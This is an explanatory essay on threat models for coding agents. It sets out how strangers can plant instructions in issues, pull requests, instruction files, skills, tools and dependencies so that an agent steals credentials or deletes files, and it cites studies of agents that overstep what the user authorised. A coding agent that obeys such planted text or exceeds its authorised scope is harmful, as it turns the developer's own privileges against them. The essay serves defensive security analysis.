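# Threat models for malicious tool execution by coding agents when the adversary has only ordinary task channels

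## What is a coding agent, and what must a threat model of one state?

A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands until a task is done. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are examples. A coding agent opens the project's files itself, runs the compiler and the tests, reads the errors and tries again, often without anyone approving each command, whereas conventional code assistants suggest code and wait for a person to accept it.

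Much of what a coding agent reads, such as bug reports, proposed changes and third-party packages, comes from people whom nobody on the project has met. An attacker who wants something done on a developer's machine may only have to write something that the agent running there will read. A threat model states what such an attacker wants and can do, and what the defender relies on.

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source library. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the library depends on packages that other people publish. The build (the automatic process that turns source code into a working program) fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, which also holds unfinished work and the credential for publishing new releases. The request is reasonable, but *SKILLSHIELD*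 (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for defending coding agents, describes a nearly identical situation as dangerous. In it, a malicious issue contains instructions for an agent that is diagnosing a build failure to fetch a script from elsewhere and run it, and the agent may comply.

### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's harness for Codex. The harness first assembles the model's input, which starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and the instructions written for the agent. These are followed by a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the working directory and, last, the developer's request.

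The model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the build. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

For the broken library, the first call might run the build and return an error log. The second might open a configuration file that the log mentions, and a third might fetch an issue where someone reports the same error. By then the model's input contains one sentence from the developer and perhaps several pages written by other people.

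Wu and colleagues write the agent as $A = (M, \mathcal{T}, P)$. Here $M$ is the language model, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools, and $P$ is the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every call to the model. The operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent, controls $P$. At step $i$,

$$a_i = M(P \oplus h_{<i}), \qquad o_i = \mathcal{T}(a_i).$$

At step $i$, the model takes the system prompt and the history $h_{<i}$, joined by $\oplus$, and produces the action $a_i$. The history contains everything the agent has received and done before that step. The tools execute the action and return the observation $o_i$, which goes into the history before the next step begins. The trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in a session.

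The formula slightly simplifies the software. Models sample their output, so the same input can lead to different actions, and an attack that works once may fail the next time. The formula also has no symbol for the harness, which stands between $a_i$ and $o_i$ and may block an action or ask the developer first. It still shows that an adversary who cannot alter the model, the tools or the system prompt can write only in $h$, and whatever enters $h$ at step 3 is still part of the input at step 30. Bolin explains that in Codex, each input within a turn is an exact prefix of the next. The harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version only when the conversation grows too long.

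### One context for instructions and data

The developer's request and the stranger's issue reach the model in one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. An attacker can therefore put instructions where the application expects data. This attack is commonly called prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for.

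SQL injection is a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only processes a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

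Harnesses do mark the difference, though imperfectly. Codex assigns each input item a role, and the roles carry decreasing weight in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Developers can also train models to respect such a ranking. This makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but does not enforce it as a file permission would, and Vassilev and colleagues judge that current mitigations do not give full protection.

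A trust boundary is where content or requests pass from a party the defender does not rely on to a component the defender does rely on. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the security policy, whether or not it deserves confidence. In the agent loop, outside text crosses a trust boundary when the harness appends it to the history, and no check at that point is reliable. The text's effects cross another boundary when the harness runs the model's next action, which ordinary code can block. David C therefore recommends that designers put most of their effort into safeguards that limit the system's actions without depending on a language model.

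### How a wrong decision becomes damage

When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, but a coding agent's output can be a command. The operating system decides whether to permit a command largely by checking which account runs it, and does not consider who thought of it. The agent uses the developer's account, so while repairing a build it can also read a publishing credential, delete unfinished work or push a change to a library's users if the developer can. Wu and colleagues add that tool calls may run without approval, so a harmful action can be executed before anyone intervenes. A checkpoint can restore deleted files, but UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* stress that a key cannot be taken back once it has left the machine.

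Full privileges are the worst case, and some harnesses grant less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that by default stops the agent from modifying files outside the current working directory and routes its internet access through a proxy that restricts which domains it can reach. According to Anthropic, most tools that make network requests also need the user's approval in Claude Code's Manual mode. Anthropic claims that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful injection. That claim looks too strong for the broken build, because the working directory holds the library's source code, and an agent that is allowed to edit it can leave something harmful for the next person who runs it.

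A sandbox also may not cover every tool an agent can use. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Whether an agent "runs with the developer's privileges" therefore depends on the installation, so a threat model has to state which permissions the agent has.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered this kind of problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the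 compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that hosted it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. His remedy was the *capability* (unrelated to an attacker's capabilities), a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

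The agent on the laptop is a deputy in the same position. It holds the developer's authority, and a stranger with no account on that machine gets it to use that authority by writing a malicious issue. But the agent is harder to repair than the program at Tymshare. That program received its two file names by separate routes, one from the user and one built in, so a redesign could tie each to its own permission. A language model mixes the developer's wishes with the stranger's before it produces a decision. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and says the possible impact is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

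The same post relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This may be acceptable for a system that summarises email, but an agent fixing the broken build would lose permission to edit and run the code, which its job requires, once it had read a stranger's issue. Wu and colleagues instead assume that the tools stay available, because an agent without a shell or file access has lost its core function.

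### The five statements of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, argues that a security claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable, as scientific claims must be. Without one, the claim that a system is secure tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute by imagining a stronger attacker. The paper divides a threat model's assumptions into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three categories, along with the type of system and the stage of its life at which the attack comes. For a coding agent, it also helps to state what the defender trusts and what counts as success.

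**Goals** are what the adversary wants. Vassilev and colleagues list four for generative systems: disrupting the service, making it serve the attacker's ends, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on misuse. Wu and colleagues list two for coding agents, harmful commands and malicious code.

**Capabilities** are what the adversary can touch, and a useful threat model has to limit them. An attacker with no limits, as Carlini and colleagues observe, could simply flip bits in the model's weights. In research on image classifiers the limit is often a number. One common measure of risk is

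$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image with correct label $y$, $x'$ is the attacker's altered copy, $f$ is the classifier, $L$ measures how wrong its answer is, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the two images. The expression is the average, over images, of the worst error that any change smaller than $\epsilon$ can cause. Testers usually can't compute this worst error exactly, so they approximate it by trying attacks.

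A distance of this kind is little use for a coding agent, since a single line in an issue may do more harm than a thousand lines of odd code. The threat model instead limits the adversary to a list of places where they can write. In the vocabulary of Vassilev and colleagues, the adversary may have query access (sending the system requests) and resource control (altering documents that the model takes in as it runs), but has no control over the model or its training data. Such an adversary works only through ordinary task channels, the routes by which content reaches the agent in normal work.

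**Knowledge** ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Wu and colleagues describe an adversary who knows the defence and how they built it, but they tested a weaker one that used fixed rewordings not tuned against the defence.

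**Trusted components** are those the adversary cannot alter at the start. For this adversary, they are the deployment infrastructure: the model weights, the system prompt, the harness code and the host machine's settings. Trusting the weights means assuming only that no one has tampered with them, because tests examine whether the model decides well.

**Success** has to be an event that a tester can observe. Suppose the malicious issue is meant to steal the publishing credential. The attack might count as successful when the model proposes the command, when the harness runs it, or only when the credential leaves the laptop. A sandbox could stop only the last of these, so testers with different definitions of success could disagree about the same trajectory. Attack success rates for coding agents are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different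 ones, a warning that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, gives for its own field.

### Harm with no adversary

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking. While repairing the build, the agent might delete a directory it mistook for leftover output, or follow an outdated README whose clean-up command now removes something valuable. The UT Austin slides include such accidents in their threat model, as well as attackers. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise outside adversarial use. A threat model built around an adversary with task channels must also exclude them, even though an outdated README and a planted one can lead to the same command and loss.

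Accidents and attacks are treated separately because they call for different tests. Running an agent on many ordinary tasks gives an estimate of how often accidents happen. An adversary, however, looks for the rare input that makes the agent fail and then uses it on purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Such a low rate is reassuring to a developer worried about accidents, but it doesn't protect against someone who is searching for the failure. Conversely, an agent that ignores every planted instruction may still delete the wrong directory by mistake.

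## What can the adversary write, and what is out of reach?

An adversary searching for an input that makes an agent fail can try only the inputs they can write. In the broken build case, a stranger might control just one issue, or an issue, a test and a package that the library installs. An agent may withstand the issue alone and still fail against all three, so a threat model has to consider each place the adversary might be able to write.

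Wu and colleagues list ten assumptions, five about the adversary (A1 to A5) and five about the defender (D1 to D5). Their defence, SKILLSHIELD, adds a written security policy to the agent's system prompt, and some of the assumptions make sense only with that design in mind.

### What the adversary has

- A1, arbitrary request content: the adversary writes a task through the channel that developers normally use.
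- A2, planted instructions: the adversary puts text meant for the agent into something that belongs to the project, whether an issue, a pull request, a package it depends on or its documentation.
- A3, reformulation: the adversary rewords or re-encodes a harmful request while keeping its purpose.
- A4, no deployment access: the adversary cannot modify the agent's code, the model's weights or the system prompt. The operator controls the code and the prompt, and the API provider controls the weights.
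- A5, policy awareness: the adversary may know that SKILLSHIELD is in place, understand how it produces its policies and read published examples of them.

Only A1 and A2 name places where the adversary can write, and different people usually hold the two capabilities. The developer with the broken build types the request, so a stranger who opens an issue has A2 but not A1. Wu and colleagues grant the adversary both because they want one policy to cover both, but their experiments use harmful requests and do not isolate instructions planted in artifacts. A3 means that a defence cannot rely on recognising a particular wording.

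A5 stops short of full knowledge. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate direct access to the complete system prompt, though they accept that users may infer its contents. How long a prompt stays secret depends on who runs the agent. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored coding models, notes that anyone who connects a harness to a model on their own machine can observe every prompt the harness sends, even if the harness is proprietary. A policy that ships inside a tool for developers' laptops is therefore easy to obtain. A policy that a company adds on its own server may stay private longer, but a defender who follows Kerckhoffs' principle would not count on that.

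An adversary may know how a component works without being able to change it. *AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, gives an authorised evaluator the agent's source code, configuration and dependencies, and a running copy. The evaluator uses these to look for attack paths, which lead from a value an attacker controls to a sensitive operation such as running a command. A typical outside attacker would not have this access, and *AgentXploit* does not assume otherwise. Someone who reads the harness's code might find a path that starts in an issue title, but they still can't edit the harness.

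The adversary in *Kerkoporta* has the kind of control that A4 forbids. It trains a model on poisoned data and publishes the weights, but after that it has no control, even over who runs the model or in which harness. A defender who downloads those weights has trusted a component that was malicious from the start, and no rule about issues or pull requests would help.

### What the defender has

The defender in this model runs the agent as a service, an internal company system or a local tool. Under D1, the defender can write the system prompt, load it before any request arrives and keep it there for the whole trajectory. This rules out a policy that the model loads only when it seems relevant, such as an ordinary skill. Under the Agent Skills standard, a harness first loads a skill's name and description, and the model loads the rest if a request appears to need it. A malicious first request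 could influence the model before it reads the policy, or induce it to skip the policy. D1 also excludes a defender who uses someone else's agent and cannot edit its prompt.

Under D2, the defender has a collection of attacks before deployment, drawn from security exercises, abuse reports or public benchmarks. Future attacks may not resemble the collection, and if it is public, the adversary can study it too.

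Under D3, the defender cannot retrain the model or otherwise repair its weights. Many operators reach the model only through a provider's API, and even those who hold the weights may find retraining too slow for a new attack. Under D4, the agent keeps its shell and file access, so the defender cannot succeed by disabling the agent. D4 would allow a check on each command, but Wu and colleagues chose to study a defence without one.

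Under D5, the defender fixes the policy before requests arrive and cannot choose a different one for each request. That choice is ruled out because it would require a detector, which an adversary could try to fool. An operator who knows an environment's threats in advance may still install a narrow policy.

None of the five assumptions lets the defender inspect packages before the agent installs them or block an operation after the model has chosen it. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does let the defender block operations. It intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel to open a file or start a process, and can deny a call before it takes effect. The defender can therefore protect a file even after the model has made the wrong decision.

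### Component by component

The table below applies these limits to a public open-source project. It also draws on Joos and Pradel's assumption that the user, the harness, the kernel, the installed system tools and the model provider can be trusted.

| Component | Who can write it | Read or executed? | Does the adversary control it at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer, or any user of a shared service | The model reads it | Under A1, yes. If the threat model trusts the user, no |
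| Issue | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | The model reads it if the agent opens it | Yes, for issues and comments they post |
| Source file | Maintainers. Others can propose changes | The model reads it, and the build or program may run it | Only changes that someone merges or checks out |
| Test | Maintainers. Others can propose changes | The model may read it, and the test runner executes it | Only changes that someone merges or checks out |
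| Instruction file | Maintainers. Others can propose changes | The harness loads it and the model reads it as guidance | Only changes that someone merges or checks out |
| Skill | Its publisher, and anyone who can edit a shared copy | The model reads it, and scripts supplied with it may run | Yes, for skills they publish, once a user enables them |
| Package | Its publisher | Installation, build or tests execute it | Yes, for their own packages. Other people's only after a compromise |
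| Tool output | Whoever controls the file, program or service behind it | The model reads it | Any part that repeats their text, or all of it if they run the service |
| System prompt | The operator | The model reads it on every call | No |
| Harness | Its vendor or the operator | The machine executes it | No |
| Weights | The model provider | Every model call uses them | No |
| Host settings | The developer or an administrator | The operating system enforces them | No |

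The difference between reading and executing matters because planted text works only if the model follows it, while planted code may run even if the model ignores every planted instruction. Joos and Pradel's attacker can submit a pull request with attack code in its tests, which the agent runs as an ordinary part of repairing a build.

An honest user can send a request that an attacker partly wrote. Joos and Pradel assume that the user submits a legitimate task but that the attacker can control parts of its description. A stranger gains this control whenever a developer pastes the stranger's issue into a request and asks the agent to fix it.

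The harness row covers the vendor's program but not tools that a user adds later. The attacker in *AgentBouncer* may provide a tool whose behaviour differs from its description, for example through an unverified server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. One such tool checks a patch as advertised but also silently deletes a system file, so the trajectory contains a normal call and the expected result. In the notation $A = (M, \mathcal{T}, P)$, this attacker has written part of the tool set $\mathcal{T}$. A4 does not specify whether an added tool counts as the agent's code.

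The last row is about settings because an adversary may have files on the machine without controlling it. Joos and Pradel allow for malicious scripts that are already in the development environment when the session begins. The user may have downloaded them, or an earlier agent run may have left them there.

### Wider and narrower adversaries

Other papers from 2026 also keep the model and the developer's request out of the adversary's reach, but they differ on almost everything else. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary write or rename files in a repository that the victim later opens. Renaming matters because even a directory name can carry text to the model. The adversary may be a contributor, someone who has compromised a dependency, or the repository's own maintainer, who can make changes without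 anyone's approval.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026), the adversary can write only one instruction file in the repository's root. The rest of the repository, the tests and the agent's configuration are out of reach. In the tests by Day and colleagues, the planted text refers to a script that the researchers had also planted. An adversary who controls only one prose file cannot add that script or weaken a test so that bad code passes.

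Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favours the adversary. The adversary knows which class of security weakness is relevant to the developer's task, and the planted file is the only instruction in a repository with a single commit. A stranger who proposes a change to an instruction file months before anyone assigns the task would know much less.

An adversary who distributes skills does not need access to the victim's repository. In *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the adversary publishes or edits skills and may also register a package for them to promote. The weights, training data, user's prompts, package manager and execution environment are out of reach. A skill continues to influence the agent across sessions and can spread to many users, so one successful attack may have a much wider effect than a poisoned issue. But a user must first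 enable the skill, and its text must keep looking useful.

Liu and colleagues also define a skill broadly enough to include project instruction files and the system prompts of one agent framework, so their adversary could sometimes write text that A4 protects. In Wu and colleagues' work, the operator's security policy is itself a skill, so the same document format is used for text the adversary can write and text it can't. Whether a skill is trusted therefore has to depend on who wrote it and who can edit it.

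Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, study an adversary who controls a live component that belongs to another team, such as a backend service or a test harness. When the victim's agent contacts the component in the course of its work, the adversary decides what comes back. With slightly simplified notation, the component's response is

$$B(x,s) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{benign}} & \text{if } \chi(x,s) = 0,\\ r_{\text{failure}} \oplus m & \text{if } \chi(x,s) = 1.\end{cases}$$

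Here $x$ is the agent's request to the component and $s is the state the component can observe. The component answers normally when the adversary's trigger function $\chi$ equals 0, and reports a failure with the malicious guidance $m$ attached when it equals 1. The function might equal 1 on a particular test or a third retry, for example.

This adversary can repeat a message if the agent ignores it, or wait until the agent has done something useful, neither of which is possible with text planted in a file beforehand. A developer who inspects the service in advance may also see only $r_{\text{benign}}$. But Fu and colleagues set strict limits on their adversary, who cannot touch the victim's repository, request, system prompt, tools or machine, and cannot force the agent to contact the component. Far fewer people can run a service that a project depends on than can open an issue.

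*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) defines three adversaries, each with all the powers of the one before. A content injector can place text in repositories and on web pages, a tool publisher can also release skills, extensions and MCP servers, and a network attacker can also alter traffic in transit. Altering traffic falls outside the ordinary task channels. Day and colleagues exclude it, and Joos and Pradel exclude it for the agent's exchanges with the model provider.

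*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an actor who cannot modify a repository's code or configuration from one who can change code and merge pull requests. An adversary who can merge is much more capable, because they no longer need to get anything past a reviewer.

A threat model needs to state its assumptions about the victim, because they can change the result as much as any of these powers. Day and colleagues assume that the developer has already marked the project folder as trusted, so the agent may use some tools without asking. A developer who approves each command has another chance to stop the same adversary. Liu and colleagues assume that users regard skills as legitimate guidance and do not check every recommended package against an official registry. These assumptions are reasonable for busy people.

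### Instruction files

Instruction files are hard to classify because anyone may propose a change to one, but the harness loads the file as guidance. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found instruction files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both) at the root of 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%). Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 had a CLAUDE.md that deferred to AGENTS.md. In those projects, one change to AGENTS.md can affect agents from several vendors.

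Codex reads AGENTS.md files before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It starts with a global file in the developer's home directory, then reads from the project's root down to the working directory, and joins the files so that later guidance overrides earlier guidance. A file in the repository therefore takes priority over the developer's global file. Direct requests still take priority over both, since *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces prompt text from Codex in which system, developer and user instructions take priority over AGENTS.md. The same prompt requires the model to obey any AGENTS.md file whose scope includes a file it changes.

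Reviewers have to watch for new instruction files as well as edits to existing ones. Codex uses at most one instruction file per directory and looks first for one named AGENTS.override.md, so a pull request that adds this file makes Codex ignore the AGENTS.md in the same directory, even though AGENTS.md itself is unchanged.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". If a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, Claude may follow either one. For rules that must hold regardless of what the model does, the documentation recommends settings and hooks, which the client enforces. Claude Code is stricter with the project's files than with the developer's own in one respect. The first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working directory, Claude Code requires approval through a dialog. This is meant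 to protect the developer from files that other people commit. The dialog covers the imported files but not the project file that imports them.

This affects what A4 protects. In the set-up that Day and colleagues tested, the harness loads AGENTS.md into the session's system context. If $P_{\text{op}}$ is the text that the operator wrote and $f$ is the text of the instruction file, the agent's next action is

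$$a_i = M(P_{\text{op}} \oplus f \oplus h_{<i}).$$

An adversary who gets a change into $f$ alters the model's standing instructions without touching anything the operator wrote. Day and colleagues therefore need the word "directly" when they say that their adversary cannot modify the system prompt. The adversary can also be sure that the change reaches the model, because the harness always loads $f$, whereas an agent may never open a given source file.

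The most workable rule is to classify each piece of text by who can write it. Under this rule, A4 protects $P_{\text{op}}$, and $f$ counts as a project artifact under A2, though it has more authority than an issue. A team with a private repository could reasonably treat $f$ as trusted if maintainers review every change. The review is then a trusted component, and the threat model should list it.

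An instruction file that a stranger proposes also has to be in the developer's working copy when the agent loads its instructions. An unmerged pull request is not there unless the developer or the agent checks it out. Codex assembles its instruction files once per run, so a root file added during a session normally isn't loaded until the next one. Claude Code can load an instruction file from a subdirectory during a session, after Claude opens another file there.

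### Access gained during a session

A4 describes the adversary before the agent has run anything. Let $I$ be the deployment infrastructure, including the host's settings, and let $W_i$ be the set of components that the adversary can write after step $i$. At the start,

$$W_0 \cap I = \varnothing.$$

One harmful command can make $W_i \cap I$ non-empty. In Joos and Pradel, the attacker's goals include taking control of the environment, for instance by adding their own key to those the machine accepts for remote login. An adversary who manages this no longer needs to write issues. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* leaves room for such gains because it rules out access to the user's machine only "beyond what the agent exposes". It also lists lasting access and higher privileges among the attacker's objectives.

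The adversary's reach depends on where each part of the infrastructure is. Weights behind a provider's API stay out of reach even if the adversary takes over the whole laptop, but weights stored on the laptop are as exposed as any other file there. Codex's global guidance is in the developer's home directory, and Codex rereads it on every run, so a command that changed the file in one session could influence later sessions in every repository. A sandbox that confines changes to the working directory would prevent this, but it would not protect the project's own AGENTS.md, which is usually inside that directory. The exposure may be wider on a hosted service. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* considers an attacker who runs code on the hosting platform and moves on to other systems.

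The adversary can also acquire new task channels. Fu and colleagues show a compromised agent writing malicious text into a new development artifact, where it later influences a freshly started agent. "At the start" must therefore refer to a particular session, because the adversary begins each session with whatever it gained in the last. Fu and colleagues reset the repository, services and dummy credentials before every trial. This makes the trials comparable, but the success rates are for first encounters, and we can infer little from them about a machine that an attacker has already used.

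A defence has to keep working despite any access it doesn't block. Joos and Pradel run untrusted tools in a container separate from the agent and from their monitor, AgentBouncer, so that a command cannot switch the monitor off. If everything runs on the developer's machine, they propose a rule that denies tools access to the monitor. SKILLSHIELD's policy is in the system prompt, so a command could change it if a local tool stores the prompt where the agent can write. A prompt on a company's server is harder to reach from the developer's machine.

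### The specification for the broken build

For the developer's laptop, the complete specification is as follows.

- The system is a coding agent with a shell, file access and an internet connection. It runs in the developer's account, without a sandbox, and does not ask before each command. The repository is public.
- The adversary wants the agent to run a harmful command or write malicious code. One concrete goal is to steal the credential for publishing releases, and the attack succeeds if the credential reaches a machine that the adversary controls.
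- The adversary is a stranger with an ordinary account on the hosting site. They can open issues, comment, and submit pull requests that contain source files, tests or instruction files. They can also publish their own packages and skills.
- Their content reaches the agent only through normal events. The agent opens the issue, someone merges or checks out the pull request, the project adopts the package, or the developer enables the skill.
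- They cannot write the developer's request, although the developer may paste their issue into it. They cannot merge changes, alter other people's packages, run a service that the tests call or intercept network traffic.
- The operator's part of the system prompt, the harness, the weights and the host's settings are out of reach when the session begins. If the agent changes any of them on the adversary's behalf, the change counts as an effect of the attack, and the adversary keeps the access for the rest of the session and for later ones.
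- The adversary knows which agent the developer uses, its default prompt and the text of any security policy. They can rehearse on their own copy, but they don't know the credential and cannot watch the developer's session.
- The defender writes the operator's part of the prompt before the session and has a collection of earlier attacks. The defender cannot retrain the model, remove the shell or choose a policy after seeing the request.

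The assumption that most favors the defender is that the adversary can't modify other people's packages. Day and colleagues, and Joos and Pradel, include an attacker who has compromised a dependency. That attacker doesn't need anyone on the project to open an issue or accept a pull request, because the project already installs the package.

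## Which outcomes count as success for the adversary?

Wu and colleagues give their adversary two goals. In G1, harmful execution, the agent uses its tools to run harmful commands, such as ones that send private data elsewhere (data exfiltration) or encrypt someone's files. In G2, harmful generation, the agent writes functional malicious code that someone could compile, pass on or run, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or a rootkit, which hides an intruder on a machine.

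### Why execution and generation need separate measures

Writing malware and damaging the developer's machine are separate harms, and either can occur without the other. If an agent writes ransomware but never runs it, the laptop is undamaged, but whoever asked for the code can use it on someone else. A monitor that checks only commands would miss this. An agent can also delete the developer's unfinished work with one command, which a scanner that looks only for malware would miss because the agent wrote none.

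Execution and generation are also scored differently. On the benchmark that Wu and colleagues use, the execution score depends on what happens in a container: 0 if the agent refuses, 1 if it tries and fails, and 3 if the attack succeeds. For generation, a language model reads the code and grades it 0, 1, 5, 8 or 10, with higher grades for more functional and harmful malware. The researchers never compile or run that code, so the grade is an estimate of what it could do. An average of the two scores would be hard to interpret, and the paper reports them separately.

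Models can refuse harmful generation requests much more often than harmful execution requests, or the reverse. Without any defence, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 78.8% of the generation requests but only 18.7% of the execution requests. Given a security policy written for the exact class of threat, Ministral-3-8B refused about 77% of execution requests but still refused no generation requests. One reason for such differences may be that harmful commands look more like normal work. In a test on DeepSeek V3.2 alone, very short policies helped the model recognise openly malicious generation requests but were too vague for execution requests that resembled ordinary coding tasks.

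Some outcomes don't fit neatly under any one goal. Suppose a user asks for a destructive program, and the agent writes it and runs it on a harmless dummy target. Nobody has lost anything, so the adversary has not achieved G1. Wu and colleagues still instruct their agents not to do this, because the user could easily point the same code at a real target. A tester measuring G2 would have to grade the program on what it could do to that real target.

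### Asset, effect and authorisation

A usable definition of harm names an asset, an effect on it that a tester can observe, and the authorisation that was missing. The asset might be the publishing credential or the library's source code. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put most of this into a formula. They study agents that do more than the user asked, with no attacker present, and call an operation $op$ overeager when

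$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \varnothing \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \varnothing\right).$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. $\Sigma$ is the state of the environment, including its files, processes and network connections, and $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ is a list of sensitive locations that the tester fixes in advance. The operation must lie outside $A$ and must either change $\Sigma$ or read from a location on the list. An agent that considers deleting a file but does not delete it fails to meet the definition. The formula also counts the unauthorised creation of a harmless temporary file, so a test of an adversary's success should specify the asset for writes as well as reads.

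Testers can often check the effect with a program. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each coding task with two tests, one for whether the agent did the task and one for whether a particular harm is present at the end. In its leading example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not append the same text twice if it runs again. The agent achieves this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch, and both tests come out positive. Fixed tests like these give the same result whoever runs them. But inspecting the files can miss a theft, because copying a credential across the network may leave every file unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, deal with this by planting marked dummy secrets and listening for them on local servers that stand in for the attacker's.

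In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) object to judging security by effects alone. They argue that security fails when an agent accepts an unauthorised task, even if it is too incompetent to finish it. This is a fair warning about weak models, since stronger ones may replace them. But a developer whose credential never left the laptop has not lost it. A test can record both whether the agent accepted the task and whether the credential left the laptop, as the 0, 1 and 3 scores do.

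### One deletion command in four situations

Suppose the agent runs a command that deletes the `archive` directory from the library's working copy. The command is correct if the developer asked the agent to remove old releases and those are what `archive` holds.

Now suppose the developer asked only for a repaired build, and a stranger's issue tells any agent reading it to delete `archive`. The same command is now an attack. Siu and colleagues would ask four questions about it:

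- Source Authorization: does whoever issued the command have the authority to issue it?
- Task Alignment: has someone with authority approved the agent's overall objective?
- Action Alignment: does this action serve the objective the agent is pursuing?
- Data Isolation: does information stay within the boundaries set for it?

The command fails on source because the stranger has no authority over the repository, and it fails on task because the developer never approved the deletion as an objective. It passes Action Alignment because deleting the directory serves the objective the agent took from the issue. Checking whether each action fits the agent's current plan therefore gives little protection once an attacker has supplied the plan.

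The issue could also be genuine. Perhaps a stale file in `archive` really does break the build, and the agent confirms this, finds that the build regenerates the whole directory, and deletes it. This is not a successful attack, because the developer's request for a repair authorised the deletion, even though a stranger suggested it. Under the rule in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), untrusted content may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise a side effect. A stricter rule that counted any action suggested by a stranger as an attack would make bug reports useless to the agent.

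Finally, the agent might delete `archive` with no issue involved, because it mistook the only copies of old releases for build leftovers. The developer loses those releases, but no adversary has succeeded.

None of these verdicts can be reached from the command's text alone. Siu and colleagues made a similar point when they went through all 45 injection tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible setting in which each would be legitimate. One author constructed the settings, so the exercise shows that innocent versions exist, but not how common they are.

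The tester therefore has to decide before the run what the developer authorised, and should be careful about telling the agent. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A test that states the limits measures whether the agent can follow a stated rule, but developers usually leave the agent to infer those limits.

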